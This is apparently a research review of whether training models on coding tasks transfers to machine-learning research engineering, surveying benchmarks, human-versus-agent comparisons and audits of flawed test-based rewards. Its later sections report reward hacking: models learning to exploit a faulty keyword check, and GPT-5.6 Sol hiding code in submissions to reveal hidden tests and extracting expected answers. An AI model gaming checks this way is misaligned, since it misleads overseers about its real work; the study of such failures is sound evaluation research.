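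Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) address the question more directly in a newer study, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 tasks in software repositories and 700 tasks in a terminal. The reward was the share of required checks that the model's work passed, or zero if the work broke anything the repository's tests protected.

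The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, though some of the individual gains could be due to chance. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. On Terminal-Bench 3, whose tasks cover seven fields including machine learning, it solved 8 of 66 tasks, compared with 1 of 74 before training. SWE-Marathon contains 20 large projects, some of them in machine learning engineering, with time limits of up to ten hours. The model solved five of them after training, up from one.

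This is encouraging, but Mehta and colleagues don't give separate results for the machine learning tasks, and at least one of the newly solved SWE-Marathon projects, a file decompressor, wasn't a machine learning task. The rise from one solved project to five is too small to rule out chance (p = 0.089), and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −3 to +42 percentage points. Surge AI, which employs the researchers, built the training tasks, and each benchmark result comes from a single run.

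The study is more informative about which habits training changed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of new software features, the untrained model's typical failed attempt passed 86% of the required tests. Training seems to have taught the model to complete the remaining work. In one case, the untrained model wrongly treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, then checked its program against data that contained the same mistake. The trained model first chose a two-dimensional solution, then worked out which problem it would solve, and tested its program on that problem and its known solution.

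Designing an independent check like this is useful in research too. But Mehta and colleagues chose their examples mainly from tasks that only the trained model solved, so the examples don't show how often it designs such checks. The trained model also took a median of 98 steps on DeepSWE, down from 150. Stopping sooner is good when there is a specification to meet, but it could reduce the score when another experiment might lower the loss.

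Coding training also seems to improve skill with a terminal, though the evidence is weaker. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model trained to imitate about 10,300 worked examples set in software repositories. Its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 47.0% to 50.0%. This gain is no larger than the uncertainty in some of the underlying scores, and the training used no rewards.

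A short literature search found no study that trains a model on software tasks and then tests it on any of the main research-engineering benchmarks. These are MLE-bench, MLE-Dojo, RE-Bench (METR's set of research engineering problems) and PaperBench, in which agents replicate published papers. For now, only indirect evidence supports the claim that training on ordinary coding tasks makes a model better at machine learning engineering.

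### Similar gains from office work

Even if a model clearly improves on research tasks after coding training, the gain might have little to do with software. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

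That 5.8-point gain is larger than the Kimi model's 4.7 points from 1,700 coding tasks. The two aren't directly comparable, because the Kimi model started at 60.1% and had less room to improve. But if practice with spreadsheets can improve bug fixing, some of the benefit of coding practice probably comes from learning to handle long tasks of any kind. After the office training, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test nearly doubled, and its edits added far fewer lines. Ritchie and colleagues think it learned to keep its goals in view and check its work, but they call this a hypothesis.

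*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also suggests that transfer depends more on other factors than on similarity of subject. Agents trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which boxes are pushed around a grid, did better in a simulated science laboratory than agents trained on more realistic household tasks. Transfer was strongest from settings that gave the agent a lot of information to process and required long plans. Work in software repositories has both features. But according to Ritchie and colleagues, the analysis covers only four settings and directly varied only the amount of information, so the role of planning is less certain.

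Two studies of short problems give mixed evidence on whether the training subject matters. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that gains in mathematics and code hardly depended on it. Training on chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, worked nearly as well as training on mathematics with a verifier. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates minimum accuracies that a trained model should reach in other subjects. Training on mathematics raised these minimums in code, general reasoning and database queries, but training on those subjects barely raised the minimum for mathematics or slightly lowered it.

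Transfer can therefore be much stronger in one direction than the other, so training on software may not help with research even if training on research helps with software. But neither study shows what happens in long tasks with tools, where an agent has more ways to fail.

### Transfer within machine learning engineering

Direct practice on machine learning tasks carries over to new ones, at least when they are similar. ML-Agent, by Liu and colleagues, and the models that Zhou and colleagues trained on SandMLE both did well on tasks outside their training. In SandMLE's case, the training tasks and the tests both came from Kaggle competitions, so the new tasks resembled the ones used in training.

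The results on 62 other competitions in MLE-Dojo help show what carried over. The last column of the table gives each score divided by the share of valid submissions, assuming invalid ones count as zero.

| Model and scaffold | Valid submissions | Score | Score per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, MLE-Dojo's own | 27% → 40% | 9.6 → 12.6 | 35 → 31 |
| 14B, AIDE | 74% → 76% | 37.7 → 37.9 | 51 → 50 |
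| 30B, MLE-Dojo's own | 71% → 84% | 29.1 → 38.6 | 41 → 46 |
| 30B, AIDE | 60% → 77% | 26.0 → 28.7 | 44 → 37 |

In three of the four comparisons, the trained model made more valid submissions, but they did not score better on average. The newly valid submissions may have come from harder competitions, which would lower the average. Still, this suggests that much of the gain came from finishing the task, a skill that software practice could also teach.

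SandMLE also gives some evidence of better modelling, based on 22 test tasks from MLE-bench. In the AIRA scaffold, the 14-billion-parameter model made a valid submission on every task before and after training, so its three extra medals after training can't have come from making more valid submissions. But this is one result on a small test.

The training method affected transfer too. Zhou and colleagues also trained models to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's work on the 60 real tasks behind SandMLE. In MLE-Dojo's own scaffold, this training cut the 30-billion-parameter model's valid submission rate from 71% to 18%, whereas training with rewards raised it to 84%.

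Imitation can work better with more examples. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) trained models on about 17,000 examples of GPT-5 working on 555 generated machine learning tasks. Their 14-billion-parameter model's score on MLAgentBench, another set of machine learning tasks, rose from 0.13 to 0.42, although results varied a lot between repetitions. Like Zhou and colleagues, Cai and colleagues didn't compare this with training on ordinary software.

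### Why model rankings can't settle the question

It would take less compute to test whether, among models that companies have already trained, the best coders are also the best research engineers. Prime Intellect's ranking of 18 models on the speedrun could supply the research engineering half of that comparison. But rankings depend partly on the scaffold. Wei and colleagues collected results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified that range from 33.6% to 53.0% across scaffolds. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model won more medals than the 30-billion-parameter one with two scaffolds and fewer with the third.

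Model rankings can also differ between tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, 50.8% to 38.8% in the same scaffold, but GPT-4o did far better than Claude on a tabular-data task in the Kaggle experiment by Yang and colleagues. Two models and one Kaggle task are far too few to establish a correlation. A fair comparison would run many models in the same scaffolds on both kinds of benchmark.

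Even a high correlation wouldn't show transfer. Suppose a model's coding score is g + e₁ and its research score is g + e₂. Here g is general ability, which comes from the model's size and its initial training on text, and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated strengths and weaknesses with equal variance. Coding practice has no effect on the research score in this example, but the correlation between the scores is

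$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(g)}{\text{Var}(g) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

If general ability has a variance of 1 and the other terms 0.25 each, the correlation is 0.8. If the comparison covers only models of similar general ability, so that the variance of general ability is 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.29. The choice of models can therefore make the relationship look strong or weak without any change in transfer.

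Companies may also train their models on research tasks without saying so. If the companies that train the most on software also train the most on research tasks, coding scores will predict research scores even if each kind of training improves only its own benchmark scores.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could answer the question by training copies of one model on different tasks. The copies need the same starting point because what a model can already do limits what it learns from all-or-nothing rewards, as Clay and colleagues found.

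One group of model copies would train on software tasks with tests, and another on machine learning tasks with scores. None of the software tasks should involve training a model. A third group would train on office tasks, to show how much of any improvement comes from practice with long tasks in general. All three groups would then take the same unseen software and research tests, in scaffolds that none of them had used in training.

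With the same machine time for running code, a group that trains on software tasks could make about 39 times as many attempts as one that trains on the original Kaggle tasks. This assumes 20 code runs per attempt and five seconds per software run, so a software attempt would need under two minutes of machine time. An attempt at one of Zhou and colleagues' small synthetic tasks would need about five minutes, at 14 seconds per run, and one at an original Kaggle task about 65 minutes, at 196 seconds per run.

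A company with a fixed budget would want a comparison at equal compute. Researchers would also need a comparison at equal numbers of attempts to find out which task a model learns more from per attempt.

Each group should have several training runs, since this kind of training can be unstable. When Snowflake trained its 4-billion-parameter model on a larger, cleaned-up set of software tasks, the model peaked at 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified and then fell to 55.6%, while its training reward barely moved. Researchers would therefore have to use separate validation tasks, not the final tests, to decide when to stop training. They could also use Arctic-SWE's check on a small set of tasks to confirm that training works in every group.

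The tests need many more than 20 projects. A test needs about 350 independent attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 40% at the 5% significance level. MLE-bench has 75 competitions, so each group would need about five attempts at each. Repeating a competition provides less evidence about performance on new tasks than trying a different one, so researchers should add tasks from other benchmarks.

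The research tests should record whether each submission is valid separately from how good the valid ones are. They should also include problems with noisy results and limited compute, where an agent has to decide which experiments to repeat. The table gives the most likely explanation for several possible results.

| Result on the research tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Software and research groups improve equally, and the office group much less | Coding practice teaches most of the skills needed |
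| All three groups improve equally | Practice with long tasks matters more than the subject |
| The software group only makes more valid submissions | Finishing work carries over, but research engineering does not |
| The research group improves much more than the others | Research engineering needs its own training tasks |

Leading models have less to gain from learning to submit working code, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with one before assuming the result applies to them.

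## Benchmarks: agents and human experts on research tasks with a score

Until someone runs that experiment, most of the evidence about leading models comes from benchmarks, which compare a model's results with people's on the same task.

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, is the usual reference point. It has seven research engineering problems, such as speeding up a kernel or a fine-tuning script, and using small experiments to choose settings for a larger model. A program scores each result. METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. About 82% of the attempts improved on the starting solution, and 24% matched or beat METR's reference solution.

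With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The 32-hour expert score is the best of several eight-hour attempts by different experts, so some of the experts' gain comes from picking the best of several people.

The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and one wrote a faster kernel than any expert did. *ResearchGym* (2026) lists the benchmark's cost at about $123, far less than eight hours of an expert's time would cost. But the agents ran out of good ideas early, while the experts kept improving their solutions.

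Those agents ran on 2024 models. A short literature search found no similar comparison for 2026 models. Recent company reports, such as those for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, compare results on such tasks with fixed thresholds, so they don't show how large a budget people would need to overtake the model.

### Kaggle medals

MLE-bench compares agents with the people who entered its 75 Kaggle competitions. An agent has 24 hours for each competition and wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the original leaderboard. In a competition with 1,000 teams or more, a bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10%. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found in *MLE-bench* that the best agent at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. With eight attempts at each competition, it won a medal at least once in 34.1% of them.

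Scores have since risen considerably. In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report medals in 70.7% of competitions after 24 hours and 76.0% after 48. The two results differ by four competitions, and each comes from a single run. When Chan and colleagues checked in 2024, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different competitions.

OpenAI's *mle bench*, the benchmark's official page, lists several competitions whose files give away the test answers. One is the pizza-request task on which Yang and colleagues trained their small model. A field in the task's data makes a perfect score trivial, but the model's scores of 0.64 to 0.66 suggest that it never found the leak. The highest score on the official page, 77.8%, belongs to a system whose developers said that it used leaked answers. The highest score without such a disclosure is 61.3%, from February 2026.

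Chan and colleagues point out that agents can also often use technology that didn't exist when the human competitors took part. Chen and colleagues' scaffold searches the web for suitable methods before it writes any code, then keeps a list of what might be limiting its score and tests one explanation at a time. On the 22 easiest competitions, it won medals with its first complete solution 57.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for a plain coding loop using the same models. The rise in MLE-bench scores therefore reflects better scaffolds as well as better models.

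Medals are also a coarse measure. In the tests reported in *MLE-World* (2026), 12 of the 17 competitions never produced a gold medal, while one competition with only 50 teams on its leaderboard produced 17 of the 31 golds. One method's gold-medal rate was 9.8 percentage points higher than another's, but it trailed by 4.4 points in average leaderboard position.

High scores on Kaggle don't guarantee good results in specialised fields. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, 2026) tested agents on medical imaging challenges where they had to do everything from preparing the data to submitting predictions. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile of human experts, so they beat almost nobody. The agents used models such as GPT-5 and scaffolds such as R&D-Agent, and GPT-5 with R&D-Agent had won medals in 35% of MLE-bench competitions. The agents lacked both medical knowledge and the engineering skill to handle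 the data.

### Repeating what people have already done

Another kind of benchmark tests whether agents can reproduce known results. In OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, an agent reads a recent machine learning paper and writes all the code for its experiments from scratch. The benchmark covers 20 papers and divides the work into 8,316 small requirements, which a language model marks. The best agent met 21.0% of them, weighted by importance. On a subset of three papers, researchers who had or were working towards a PhD reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. As in RE-Bench, the agent led in the early hours and people overtook it later. These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

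*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* uses 19 improvements from the early history of the nanoGPT speedrun. The agent starts with the script that held the record before each improvement and tries to match the next record. Its score is the share of the human speedup that it recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{human}}}$$

If people cut the training time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent gets it down to 9.2, the agent has recovered 0.8 of the 2 minutes, or 40%.

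Agents could receive up to three kinds of hint: pseudocode for the change, a plain-language description, and a summary in the style of a short paper. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the gain on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode and 46% with all three hints in the best scaffold. It failed to recover more than half of the gain even when told in detail what to change, so a lack of ideas was not its only problem.

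In a further test, small failures accumulated when o3-mini had to build on its own earlier scripts instead of the human ones. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third.

Newer models would probably do much better on these 19 tasks, but partly from memory. When METR started Claude Opus 4.7 from an old speedrun script, the model wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one of them. A related test by the company Intology gives agents no internet access and about 2.7 days on eight processors. According to Prime Intellect, the agents recover less than 10% of the progress humans made in five months.

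PostTrainBench compares agents with the developers of small language models. An agent has ten hours on one processor to turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that can do mathematics, write code or answer medical questions. Chen and colleagues list the best agent, Claude Fable 5, at an average of 41.8, while the developers' own released versions average 51.1. The developers had far more time and compute. An agent has beaten them in only one of the seven subjects, the use of software functions, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 to their 85.

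### Eighteen models on the speedrun

The most detailed recent test is Prime Intellect's August 2026 study, which covered 153 runs with 18 models on the fewest-steps track of the speedrun. Each agent had eight Nvidia H200 processors and no internet access. It received a training script, rules and an instruction to keep lowering the number of steps without asking for help. It was also told that a better method existed.

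The starting script needed 3,290 steps to pass the study's statistical test. The best human result, which the contest had not yet accepted, was 2,600 steps. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting script and the best human result. The table shows the best run for some of the models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
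| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 2.7 | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

The runs varied widely in duration, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time, number of experiments or amount of text written. A separate language model checked the runs every hour and found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

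The results vary a lot from run to run. Two runs of the same model in the same scaffold typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps at that point, which could easily have been luck. The differences between the top and the bottom of the table are much too large to be luck.

Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs of each model and continued only the most promising one. If single runs follow a normal distribution, a typical gap of 54 steps between runs implies a standard deviation of about 48, and the best of three runs will be about 40 steps better than the average run. The table therefore shows what a model can do with some luck, and makes every model look more reliable than it is.

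### Careful experiments with familiar ideas

The models mostly found the same ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of methods after one run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful normalisation method because of its own bugs. Weaker models also discarded gains too small to set a record on their own.

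Stronger models repeated borderline experiments with three random seeds and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. The rules' figure for this noise was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. Measuring the noise may not have caused the better results, since stronger models may be more likely both to measure it and to score well, but it would have helped an agent spot real improvements that looked like noise under the official figure.

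The best agents also rechecked earlier decisions. Each time they added a change to the script, they removed the older changes one at a time to see which still helped. Kimi K3 deleted two parts that had produced its previous record, because a new form of normalisation had made them useless. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already tried under an older version of the script. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that each made the result worse on its own but improved it together. Late in Fable 5's run, one retest saved 31 steps.

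Training would not necessarily teach these habits. The reward that Liu and colleagues used for single steps would penalize the first change in each of Fable 5's pairs. A reward for the final score of a long run could credit the whole sequence, but a run of several days on eight processors uses a great deal of compute to produce one score.

Other speedrun records show that most agents fall far short of this standard. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments from eight earlier runs. Of the results that agents judged to be improvements, only 16% beat the run's best, yet agents built later experiments on 91%. In a chip design benchmark, the figures were 29% and 52%.

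None of Prime Intellect's runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning scripts combined variants of known techniques, such as averaging the model's weights near the end of training or keeping the learning rate high for longer. Prime Intellect had cut off the agents' internet access, partly because agents in its earlier experiments relied too much on other people's entries. The agents seemed slightly more creative without it, but not enough to come up with a fundamentally new method.

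The company isn't sure whether the cause is the contest or a real limit of the models. The contest counts steps and gives no extra credit for novelty, and combining known techniques was clearly a good strategy for agents that started 690 steps behind the record. However, METR analysed 82 human records from the timed version of the speedrun and found that early ones mostly borrowed or adapted existing techniques, while later ones were increasingly original. Entrants in that version can change much more than the optimiser, which leaves more room for invention. A fairer test of originality would start the agents at the human record, whose script already includes the known techniques.

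### Large speedups from a slow start

Anthropic uses a similar task to track its own models. A model receives code that trains a small language model and tries to make the code run faster. Prime Intellect notes that the task runs on CPUs instead of GPUs. Anthropic reports that its best model sped up the code by about 3× in May 2025 and about 52× in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

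The progress over those 11 months is striking, but a speedup of 52× against a person's 4× doesn't mean that the model is 13 times as good. A 4× speedup is two doublings and 52× is about 5.7, so a person would need 11 to 23 hours to reach 52× if every doubling took equally long. Later doublings are usually harder, so the true figure is probably higher. Measuring how long people take to reach 52× would give a more useful comparison than their time to reach 4×.

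The speedup also depends on how slow the original code was. A program that wastes most of its running time leaves room for a huge improvement, whereas entrants have already removed most of the waste from a speedrun script. The task shows that models have become very good at finding known inefficiencies, a valuable skill in a research team with a lot of hastily written code, but not that they could make a company's main training code even twice as fast. Anthropic also designs the task, trains the models and reports the scores, so outsiders can't easily check whether similar tasks were part of the training.

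### The budget at which people overtake agents

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure, the "expenditure horizon", that avoids the problem of starting code that is slow. It applies to problems that people have already worked on for a long time. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the experts on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

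METR tried this on the timed speedrun. It first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two prolific contributors said that six of their records had taken about 142 hours in total and had cut the training time by 9.8%. Together with estimates by a language model for other records, this suggested about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. If a(x) is the agent's speedup in percent after spending x dollars, the horizon x* is the point where

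$$a(x^*) = \frac{x^*}{2500}$$

Six models then started from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including processor costs. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, and made the script about 1.5% faster. People would be expected to make it about 4% faster for the full $10,000. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a gain of about 1%. The gains reported by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their scripts, so their horizons were zero.

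Not all of the remaining gains were useful. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The rest relied on fragile tricks, such as freezing part of the model once the loss was almost at the target. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the script loads data, which the model came up with after studying the timings in its training logs. Most of the other changes adjusted settings, and the maintainer thought they would help less with training other models.

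The estimates depend heavily on the cost of human work. METR recalculated the horizons with two other values:

| Cost of a 1% speedup by people | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The order of the two models is reversed in the first row, and the $14,400 in the last row exceeds the experiment's budget. The human cost could well be higher than $2,500, because METR did not count about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about the contest. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported. METR's scaffold was probably wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

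The size of the gains is more certain than the horizons, and other systems have had similar results. *Aster* lists three speedrun records set by AI systems, which cut the training time by 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. An agent that closes much of the gap when it starts far behind the record may therefore add only about 1% when it starts at the record. Running the agent again wouldn't necessarily double that gain, because it may find the same improvements. The gain of about 1% is the better guide for a company whose code is already well tuned.

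### What the agent receives at the start

All of these benchmarks do part of the research before the agent begins.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, the speedrun, Anthropic's task | Problem, measure and a starting solution | Improvements |
| MLE-bench | Problem, measure and data | Method and code |
| PaperBench | Problem, method and reported results | Code and experiments |

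In the speedrun, for example, the organisers made the decisions in the first two phases of Epoch AI's list of research work, so an agent could reach the human record without being able to make any of them. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* describes the skills it tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable research agent, and suggests that future tasks make agents define some of their own measures of success.

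Benchmark designers and developers choosing training tasks both need results that are easy to check, so benchmark scores may rise faster than overall research ability. METR adds that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they train their models on the speedrun. If they do, even the scores on that contest would overstate how well the models handle new problems.

Designers can still test some research judgement within a scored task by making part of what they provide unreliable. The noise figure in Prime Intellect's rules had this effect on a small scale, because an agent that trusted it was more likely to miss real gains. A larger test could give agents a validation set that doesn't match the real goal, or a poorly tuned baseline, and record whether they notice before they start improving the score.

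## Audits: when work passes the check and is still wrong

Training and benchmark results are only as reliable as the checks behind them, and some kernel speedups have disappeared under stricter tests. A check can err by accepting wrong work (a false positive) or rejecting correct work (a false negative).

Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts at a task and 20 are correct. A check that accepts every correct attempt and 10% of the wrong ones rewards 8 bad attempts beside the 20 good ones, so 29% of the rewards go to bad work. With the same check, that share rises steeply as the task gets harder:

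| Correct attempts out of 100 | Wrong attempts accepted | Share of rewards going to wrong work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 20 | 8 | 29% |
| 5 | 9.5 | 66% |
| 1 | 9.9 | 91% |

Even in the last row, training can push the model in the right direction if the errors are random, because a correct attempt always earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.1 on average. But if the wrong attempts that pass have something in common, the model can learn to produce that feature, and then more than 10% of wrong attempts will pass.

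In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a perfect check and used it to train small models to add and subtract decimals. Random errors mostly slowed learning, and so did false negatives. When the check rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect check.

False positives did lasting damage. When the check accepted answers that were only close, nearly every attempt passed after about 50 steps, which left the models no differences to learn from. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly" instead, accuracy rose but leveled off too early. A check's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted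 the damage. These experiments used planted errors and simple arithmetic, so they show possible failures but don't measure how often they occur.

### Software tasks that reward a wrong patch

A software training task usually consists of an issue, some tests, and the fix that the project's developers accepted. The people who assemble such tasks normally confirm only that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the accepted fix. For Arctic-SWE, Liu and colleagues also gave an agent all three parts of each task and had it write plausible but wrong patches, as well as correct patches that differed from the accepted fix, and run the tests on both.

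Of 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual confirmation, 5,351 (30.0%) gave full reward to a wrong patch, and 3,143 (17.6%) gave no reward to a correct one. One task was to make an image-inverting function work on pure black-and-white pictures. The test called the function but didn't check the result, so a patch that returned the picture unchanged earned full reward. In another task, a program's help text left out an option. A patch that added the option to the printed text earned no reward, because the test also required the function to return the text.

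The 30% is the share of tasks for which the agent found at least one passing patch that a language model judged to be wrong. It doesn't measure how often a model in training would write such a patch.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a collection called SWE-Gym to measure how often patches that pass the tests are wrong. Of 1,854 different passing patches written by an untrained 9-billion-parameter model, 26.1% were wrong. This count is conservative, because a patch counted as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that used to work. Another 37.3% remained undecided.

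False negatives were even more common in SWE-Gym, where 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged by the models had a test that rejected a correct fix. Two of the researchers checked a small sample without seeing the verdicts. Both agreed with 33 of 45 verdicts that a test required something unstated. One agreed with 10 of 15 verdicts that a patch was wrong, and the other agreed with 12. The true rates may therefore be somewhat lower.

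### The same faults in benchmarks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 tries. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems. The tests required specific implementation details in 35.5% of the problems and checked for features missing from the description in 18.8%. For example, one set of tests imported a function named get_annotation, so a working solution that gave the function another name failed.

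The 59.4% applies only to these 138 problems, the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. Zhang and colleagues found a similar concentration of faulty tests among hard tasks. In their sample of original SWE-Gym tasks, a test rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks the untrained model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

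A model can also pass a flawed test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human judgement found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while a separate group of engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, which is higher than the share of sound tasks, so they must have passed some broken ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular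 AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Only 4.1% of SWE-bench Pro tasks had tests that let incomplete work through in the automated review, and 9.4% in the engineers' count, far below the 30% in Arctic-SWE's audit. The audits differed in method as well as in tasks. OpenAI's review relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include wrong patches that passed. Liu and colleagues searched specifically for those patches.

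### Passing code that maintainers would not accept

A patch can pass the tests and still be unusable as written. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a passing patch needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had taken for the whole task.

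In March, METR (2026) published a larger study with four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model scores 50% if maintainers would merge its patches for 34% of the issues.

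After this adjustment, the merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score, and METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the passing patches. Rejected patches had poor style, ignored the project's conventions, broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue. The maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

The study also suggests that merge rates are rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference largely disappears when METR counts only models that led the field when they were released. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each model had one attempt with no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. In research code that someone will run once, style matters less, but a patch that passes while doing the wrong thing matters more, because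 a faulty experiment can still print a believable number.

Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, which examined whether a test could reject some correct solution to a hard problem. METR examined whether the tests had rejected a correct patch among those the maintainers reviewed.

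### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can change a result even more than bad tests do. METR's main measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

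| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. The lowest may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removes all the data on several long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR considers none of the three reliable, and judges from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

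### How much repair helps

Optimists about training on scored tasks can reply that developers can find and fix these faults. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a model on 7,500 tasks that had survived their audit, including 1,233 whose descriptions they had rewritten to state what the tests required. Snowflake reports that this model scored 1.3 to 7.5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, across all five checkpoints, than one trained on 7,500 other tasks. But about 91% of the comparison tasks had failed the audit, compared with 58% of the whole collection, so the gain over training on unfiltered tasks would probably be smaller.

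Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer test. They trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on original and audited sets of 512 tasks, matched for difficulty, and repeated each training run three times. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
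| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

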